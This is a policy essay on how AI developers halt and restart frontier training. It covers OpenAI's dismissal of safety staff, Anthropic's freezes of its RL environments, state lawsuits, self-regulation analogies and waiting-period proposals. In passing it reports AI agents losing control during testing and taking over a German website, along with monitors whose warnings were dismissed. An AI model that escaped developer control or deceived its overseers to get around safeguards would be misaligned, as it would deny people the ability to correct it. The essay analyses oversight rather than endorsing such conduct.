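On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it. OpenAI resumed training the same day, but the public did not learn of this until three weeks later. Neither side has linked the dismissals to the restart.

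OpenAI and the safety team members it fired disagree about the reasons. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove that access when she asked.

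OpenAI said that all three safety researchers it fired had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo the company gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide who is right. Employers often withhold such details for legal reasons, so their absence is weak evidence either way.

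Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Even if OpenAI enforced a real rule in good faith, it may have left other staff afraid to talk to evaluators. Nobody has published figures on whether staff now raise fewer concerns, and the three have an obvious interest in saying that they do.

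The letter does not mention the training halts, but the dispute could affect how people judge the next restart. Korbak and Balesni were among the people best able to tell METR what had gone wrong in July. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. If OpenAI did cut auditors' access, outsiders would find it even harder to learn whether a repair had worked.

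A reorganisation at OpenAI raises the question of who can call a halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold. Senior people in the teams that ship the product, whom OpenAI has not named, now make that decision. Calcalist reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would create "deeper integration" between safety work and model development. People inside a product team may spot a fault sooner, but they have more to lose from stopping.

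### Anthropic's transfers and freezes

Anthropic's reassignment of staff is the best evidence of how a company ended a halt in view of its employees. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

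These criteria are a kind of restart condition, and employees could see whether managers enforced them. A team that had to stay on security work after its deadline would have learned more about the company's priorities than it could from an announcement. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said whether managers made exceptions, so outsiders can't judge its priorities in the same way.

The company also froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks used to train its models) for about a month from April. It asked the staff who had built them to test and repair them during the freeze. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and says it returned those to use only after fixing them. When it ended its summer halt, it resumed most reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk environments out of use until a person had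 reviewed them or an updated monitor was ready.

Restarting in stages gives staff a reason to report faults, because one flawed environment can stay paused without holding up the others. But Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training too long. An engineer whose warning was also dismissed might not send another.

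Staff surveys would show how employees respond to halts better than departures and letters do, because those overrepresent unhappy employees. A company could ask the same questions about safety climate before a halt and after the restart, and count how many hazards staff report each month. None of the AI companies discussed here has published such figures.

### How regulators escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe how regulators should respond when companies fail to control themselves. A regulator starts with persuasion, at the bottom of an enforcement pyramid. If that fails, it moves up through warnings, fines and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that most companies will comply at the bottom if they can see that the regulator is able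 to reach the top.

Under this approach, regulators have reason to escalate if the same fault recurs or a company conceals information, but not if the company restarts quickly and the repair holds. California's dealings with Cruise and Waymo roughly followed this pattern. The approach also needs penalties of intermediate severity, which California's DMV lacked in 2023.

California has also taken a harder line with OpenAI, suing the company in November 2026. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes the attorney general's claim that OpenAI had "endangered the public". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing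 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI kept moving forward with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. It comes no closer than that to accusing the company of restarting too soon after a halt. No court has decided these allegations. They suggest that the state moved up the pyramid because of the number of incidents and the lack of information about them.

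Late disclosure had provoked calls for a compulsory halt even before OpenAI's second halt. The critic Gary Marcus had urged calm after the Hugging Face attack, but on 4 September he wrote in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) that the company could no longer be trusted. He changed his mind after learning that OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks, without telling the public, that its agents had taken over a German website.

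### When self-regulation works

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied case of companies promising to regulate themselves. The US industry adopted it in 1988, four years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Members did not reduce their emissions faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they did so more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalty for members that ignored its code.

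The same programme seems to have done much better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69 per cent. The estimate depends on how well their method separates the programme's effect from other differences between members and non-members. If both results are right, self-interest may explain the gap, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant while emissions mostly harm its neighbours. By analogy, an AI company's halt to protect its model weights from theft needs less outside checking than a halt to protect people outside the company.

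In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when promises of self-regulation lead to real improvement. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of these sites had committed to find and disclose their own violations. They were more likely to keep this commitment if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, and if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Sites with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to keep it.

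Those findings give regulators a reason to check a developer's record. If a company's repair has already failed, regulators have less reason to let it set the terms of another halt. A halt that no regulator demanded is a better sign than one made under threat. However, the sites that kept their promises were heavily inspected, and no AI training programme is. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

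### Distrust of the September call for a pause

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) describes how quickly officials and investors objected. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had repeatedly called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but that his proposals would also help Anthropic's business in the long run.

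Anthropic was about to seek a stock-market valuation of around $2 trillion while warning that its product might destroy humanity. Businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models feared that new rules would restrict them. Critics also doubted that METR was independent enough to check the companies, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

The companies responded by offering more outside scrutiny and asking for rules that would bind them too. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' access. Anthropic had already said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for slowing the whole industry. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and said that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

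These offers partly address the complaint that nobody can check what the companies do. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank monitors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot. The offers also don't address Sacks's suspicion, since a common pause could protect the leaders' position however well someone monitors it. Anthropic's leaked draft bill probably strengthened that suspicion. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

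The charge of regulatory capture is much weaker against a company that halts alone, because that company loses ground to its competitors. In the objections Olson reports, nobody complained that OpenAI or Anthropic had restarted too quickly that summer, although the public already knew that both had resumed most of the halted training. Officials who thought the companies wanted to protect their lead would have doubted them even if no halt had ever ended early.

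### Whether the law requires notice

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI do not require developers to announce when they halt or restart training. They require developers to report certain incidents, so a regulator may learn of a halt only if it follows such an incident.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Where a halt or restart might appear |
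|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Confidential summaries of the risk from internal use of models, normally every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Incident reports, which cover corrective measures, with updates until the developer resolves the incident |

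The definitions of an incident leave out much of what happened in 2026. Under SB 53, an incident is a loss of control that kills or injures someone, a catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The query to a public chatbot that led to OpenAI's second halt probably met none of these tests. Anthropic would not have had to report its November delay anywhere, because no incident preceded it.

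SB 53 can make a halt binding if a company writes a rule for halting into its published safety framework. The company must then follow the rule and may not make materially false statements about whether it has. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is trivial for a company worth $2 trillion. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

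The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell their managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and must tell them every month what has been done in response, which is the feedback that the Australian hospital staff said they lacked. But the law does not protect disclosures to private evaluators such as METR. An engineer who thinks a restart came too early therefore has more legal protection when telling the attorney general than when telling outside evaluators, even though the evaluators are the most likely to understand the fault.

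## Rules that fix in advance when a halt may end

California's SB 53 holds a company to the halting rule it publishes, so the law's effect depends largely on how the company writes that rule. Most published rules cover when to stop but include little about when to restart. This matters because a developer can sincerely intend to stay halted until it has repaired a fault and still change its mind halfway through. Observers who foresee this will discount the promise to stay halted from the start.

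### Why a sincere promise may not last

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer nobody to live there, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But people know that it will protect their houses once they are built, so they build, and the government pays. This happens even though everyone is far-sighted and well informed, because people act on what they expect the government to do later, and by the time it decides, it can no longer influence what they did.

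A halted developer can face the same problem. In an invented example, a repair takes 20 days. The developer loses 5 a day for the first ten days of the halt and 8 a day after that, because rivals are pulling ahead. Fortune (2026) described a similar worry at OpenAI and Anthropic, that customers would switch to a more capable competitor. If the developer restarts after ten days with the repair half done, it expects to lose 60 from accidents. On the first day, a regulator must decide whether to rely on the developer's promise to finish the repair or to order a 30-day halt, which allows a margin for error.

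| What happens | Developer's loss |
|---|---|
| The regulator relies on the promise and the developer keeps it | 50 + 80 = 130 |
| The regulator relies on the promise and the developer restarts after ten days | 50 + 60 = 110 |
| The regulator orders a 30-day halt | 50 + 160 = 210 |

The regulator can also calculate that on day ten the developer will lose 80 by waiting and 60 by restarting, and will therefore restart. So the regulator orders the 30-day halt, and the developer loses 210. If the developer could have made an unbreakable promise to wait, it would have lost only 130, and the public would have been just as safe.

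### Binding oneself and leaving a way out

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, argued that people can gain by limiting their own later choices. He described a clinic in Denver where cocaine users could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address the letter to the state medical board. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic would mail the letter. The threat worked because someone else held the letter and ran the test.

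In the example of the 20-day repair, a penalty of more than 20 for restarting early could replace the letter. With a penalty of 25, the developer would lose 85 by restarting on day ten and 80 by waiting, so it waits and never pays the penalty. The regulator can therefore rely on the developer's promise.

A penalty can also be too large. If attackers are exploiting a security hole on day ten, only the halted model can find it quickly, and the developer would lose 300 by waiting, the developer should restart the model. It will if the penalty is below 240. Any penalty between 20 and 240 therefore prevents the ordinary breach but still permits the emergency restart.

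Susanne Lohmann described a similar compromise for central banks in 1992. In Lohmann's model, a government gives control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. The government can dismiss the banker, but doing so would harm the government. It would accept that harm in an extreme crisis but not in a mild recession, so in an extreme crisis the banker gives way before the government has to act.

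The penalty need not be money, since an audience that notices a breach can punish it in other ways. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, points out that audiences differ in which excuses they can evaluate. Voters notice when a government dismisses a central banker, but most can't judge a technical reason for missing a monetary target, whereas specialists can. A developer could therefore promise the public a few things that anyone can check, such as same-day notice of a restart, and let expert evaluators judge any exceptions.

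Escape clauses create a risk that people will act in ways that trigger them. If currency traders expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate under pressure, they sell the currency and so create that pressure. Similarly, a developer that reserves the right to restart when rivals catch up gives them another reason to hurry.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges use rules known as circuit breakers to halt trading and restart it within minutes. In the United States, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next day.

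The 7 per cent rule halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March prices fell further after the restart, and the index closed 12 per cent down. Accusing the exchanges of restarting too soon would have been odd, because they had promised only a 15-minute break, not that prices would be steady by the end of it.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the four halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and regulators made the scheme permanent the following year. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rules, and I know of no measurement of whether traders trusted the fourth halt less than the first. The halts also required little trust, because each one starts when a public number reaches a set level and ends after a fixed time.

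China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a scheme that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it moved 7 per cent. The index fell through both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The securities regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days. Its spokesman blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as prices near a threshold because they fear being unable to sell later. The thresholds were so close together that investors could take the 15-minute halt as a sign that the market might soon close. But prices kept falling later that month without the scheme, so it was not the only cause of the falls.

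Developers might also rush as they approach a threshold, for example by finishing a training run before the next scheduled test. Circuit breakers are a good template for brief halts to check an alarm, like those under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because they give people time to think, but they are a poor one for halts that require a repair, because waiting 15 minutes doesn't fix a faulty model.

### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

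Many large clinical trials have an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians. Its members can compare the results of treated and untreated patients during the trial, while the company and the doctors treating the patients usually cannot. The board recommends whether to continue, pause or stop the trial, guided by thresholds that it and the company agreed on beforehand.

Setting the thresholds in advance prevents people from checking the data repeatedly until they see what they want. If researchers test a useless drug five times as results come in, with a 5 per cent risk of a false success each time, the chance of at least one false success is about 14 per cent. One common rule therefore requires far stronger evidence early on. At the first of five checks, the result must be so extreme that chance would produce it in only about 1 in 200,000 trials, while at the last check the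 threshold is about 4 in 100.

A restart condition should fix how many times the developer may run a safety test, as well as the score needed to pass. If a bad repair has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, and the developer tests it daily until it passes, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing within 20 days, assuming the results are independent.

Under such a system, AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed neurological symptoms. After an independent review, the British regulator let the British trial resume within a week, but the American trial did not restart until 23 October. More than 32,000 people eventually joined the American trial, so the pause did not prevent recruitment. Their participation is weak evidence of trust, because many volunteers wanted early access to a vaccine.

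In March 2021 the American trial's monitoring board showed it was willing to contradict the company. AstraZeneca had announced that the vaccine was 79 per cent effective. The board told the company and US health officials that this figure might rest on outdated data, and the officials made its concern public. Within days, AstraZeneca revised the figure to 76 per cent. The dispute may have made people trust the vaccine less, but it gave them a reason to believe the board the next time it approved something.

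### Six rules for a developer

An AI developer could adopt six kinds of rule for ending a halt. Each deals with a different way a restart can go wrong.

| Rule | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published restart condition | The developer lowers its standard during the halt | The wording is vague, or the company rewrites it |
| Confirmation by an outside body | The developer gives a false or careless account of the repair | The reviewers lack access, skill or independence |
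| Minimum length | Managers give in to pressure within days | Work stays idle after an easy repair |
| Prompt notice of restart | The developer restarts quietly, as OpenAI did in October 2026 | Outsiders learn the date but not whether the repair worked |
| Financial penalty | The developer restarts early to keep up with rivals | A rich company pays it, or a cautious one avoids halting |
| Regulator's consent | The developer accepts a risk that falls mainly on other people | Officials are slow, short of expertise or under political pressure |

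Prompt notice is the easiest requirement to justify because a company loses almost nothing by announcing a restart the day it happens. Outside confirmation is more useful but takes time, unless the reviewers already know the company's systems. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. They could probably check a repair within days, but they would also need the right to publish their conclusion to help the public judge a restart.

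A minimum halt length is the crudest of the six rules because it sets the same minimum wait for a configuration error as for a deep flaw in a model. It is most useful where nobody can inspect the repair.

Requiring a regulator's consent to resume works better when the regulator has a deadline to respond. When the FDA halts a clinical trial, the company cannot resume without permission, but the agency must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its concerns. Amodei wants the US government to be able to block dangerous training, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because so little about these risks can be measured yet.

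### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme in which all the leading developers would halt related work when one developer discovers a dangerous ability in a model.

1. Developers or outside testers check the most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research.
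3. Other developers learn of the failure and halt their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, preferably under outside supervision.
5. Developers resume work only when they have reached a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for restarting stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. This should also reduce the number of cycles. Suppose a developer halts whenever a model succeeds at 20 or more of 100 dangerous tasks. If safeguards lower the model's true success rate only to 20 per cent, the next test will trigger another halt about half the time. At a true rate of 10 per cent, only about one test in 500 would.

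The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in who decides when a halt ends. If halting is voluntary, each developer decides alone. If the developers have signed a contract, they decide together. In the other two versions, either an auditor hired by all the developers or a regulator decides. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor particularly promising because it is more reliable than public pressure and easier to arrange than a new law.

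The paper also identifies several weaknesses. A developer bound by a contract could carry on and pay the fine. An agreement among competitors to stop work might break antitrust law. If developers use different auditors, a company that is falling behind might want to trigger a halt to catch up. The paper leaves the thresholds for stopping and restarting to further research. Experts seem to agree much more readily on the need to stop. In a survey the paper cites, 93 per cent of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities.

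By 2026, part of the shared-auditor version existed. The paper named ARC Evals, now METR, as the only organisation that then seemed able to act as the auditor. METR was to review the summer's incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither company is known to have given METR a say over when training restarts, or to have agreed to halt when the other does.

### How the companies' own rules have changed

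Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, used to call for a pause until the company had the required safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. In Version 3, from early 2026, the company promises to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios.

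This clause excuses a restart when Anthropic would be most tempted to make one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, so an outsider could hardly prove a breach. But the clause is more honest than an absolute promise that the company expects to break, and a lone halt may achieve little if a less careful rival is about to build the same thing. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a related condition in a company report from June 2026, under which Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. That condition would give rivals a reason to slow down, whereas the clause about Anthropic's lead gives them a reason to catch up.

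OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in a similar direction. The first version, from December 2023, required development of a model to stop if the risk remaining after safeguards was "critical". The April 2025 version calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work.

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is a better escape clause than Anthropic's because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used it and could check at least its claim about the other developer's release.

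In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that much of the document dated from 2023 and that the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. That is a good reason to update it, but OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold at the time, and a company that rewrites its rules during a halt could make its own restart easier. It could avoid suspicion of this by promising that the rules in force when a halt begins will apply until it ends.

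### Waiting periods

Amodei's November essay proposed a different kind of rule, a fixed wait before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He suggested that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait. Its commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", so Anthropic can use the model for other work straight away.

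Two groups have estimated how much these waits would delay more powerful AI. Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones, a "superhuman AI researcher" and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the first roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, and expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

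| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. Both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The delay is longer for later milestones, presumably because companies must build more generations of models to reach them and each generation has its own wait. This repetition may also be why the 14-day wait delays AI much more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of a single training run, for which Lifland estimated a delay of 2 to 3 days.

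The waits delay research by less than their combined length. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay if research stopped completely during each one. Gould and Bostock find a much smaller delay because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

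All these figures could be too high. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If the wait covered only major new models, a company could keep improving its research tools through minor updates. Even on the generous assumptions, Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the "extra year or two" he had hoped for.

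A fixed wait helps credibility because nobody can call ending it on schedule a broken promise. A company could complete many such waits without teaching observers to expect early restarts. But the end of a wait is not evidence that the model is safe. Outsiders also can't see when Anthropic finished training a model or which model its researchers are using.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a design that is easier to check. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of the model, and the wait would begin when the auditor receives it. Until the wait ends, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90. The developer could not end it early on its own. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version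 early to deal with one specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

### Whether strict rules discourage halting

The main objection to strict restart rules is that a developer may avoid halting if it knows restarting will be difficult. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue that policymakers likewise hold back from strong exchange rate commitments, largely because of what they would lose by breaking them.

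How much a restart rule discourages halting depends mainly on how many days it adds to the halt. The next table uses the same developer as before, which loses 5 a day, needs ten days to investigate and repair, and could prevent a harm of 1,000 by halting.

| How the halt ends | Length | Loss | Chance of harm needed to justify halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer restarts when the repair is done, and observers accept this | 10 days | 50 | 5% |
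| There is no rule, and the developer waits until day 14 to avoid suspicion | 14 days | 70 | 7% |
| An outside body confirms the repair within two days | 12 days | 60 | 6% |
| The halt must last at least 30 days | 30 days | 150 | 15% |
| A regulator takes 30 days to approve the restart | 40 days | 200 | 20% |

Slow rules do discourage halting, as the objection says. If the chances of harm behind the developer's warnings are spread evenly between 5 and 25 per cent, a 20 per cent threshold for halting would lead it to ignore three quarters of them. But a rule requiring quick outside confirmation discourages halting less than having no rule, if observers distrust quick restarts and would accept the reviewers' word. The review takes two days, whereas without it the developer would have waited four days for the sake of appearance.

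Lighter rules for brief halts would help too. A developer might only have to announce a halt if it ends within three days, but need outside confirmation if it lasts longer. Some managers would then hurry to restart on the third day, much as Chinese investors hurried to sell before the market closed. Reviewers could check for this by inspecting a random sample of short halts.

Another answer is to take the decision to halt away from the developer, as coordinated pausing does when a model fails a test. This makes a halt harder for the developer to avoid once a model has failed, but it also gives the developer more reason to avoid failing. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers who run their own tests may, intentionally or not, do so in a way that keeps their models below the threshold. An automatic halt therefore needs outside testers to run the tests that trigger it, as well as outside reviewers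 when it ends.
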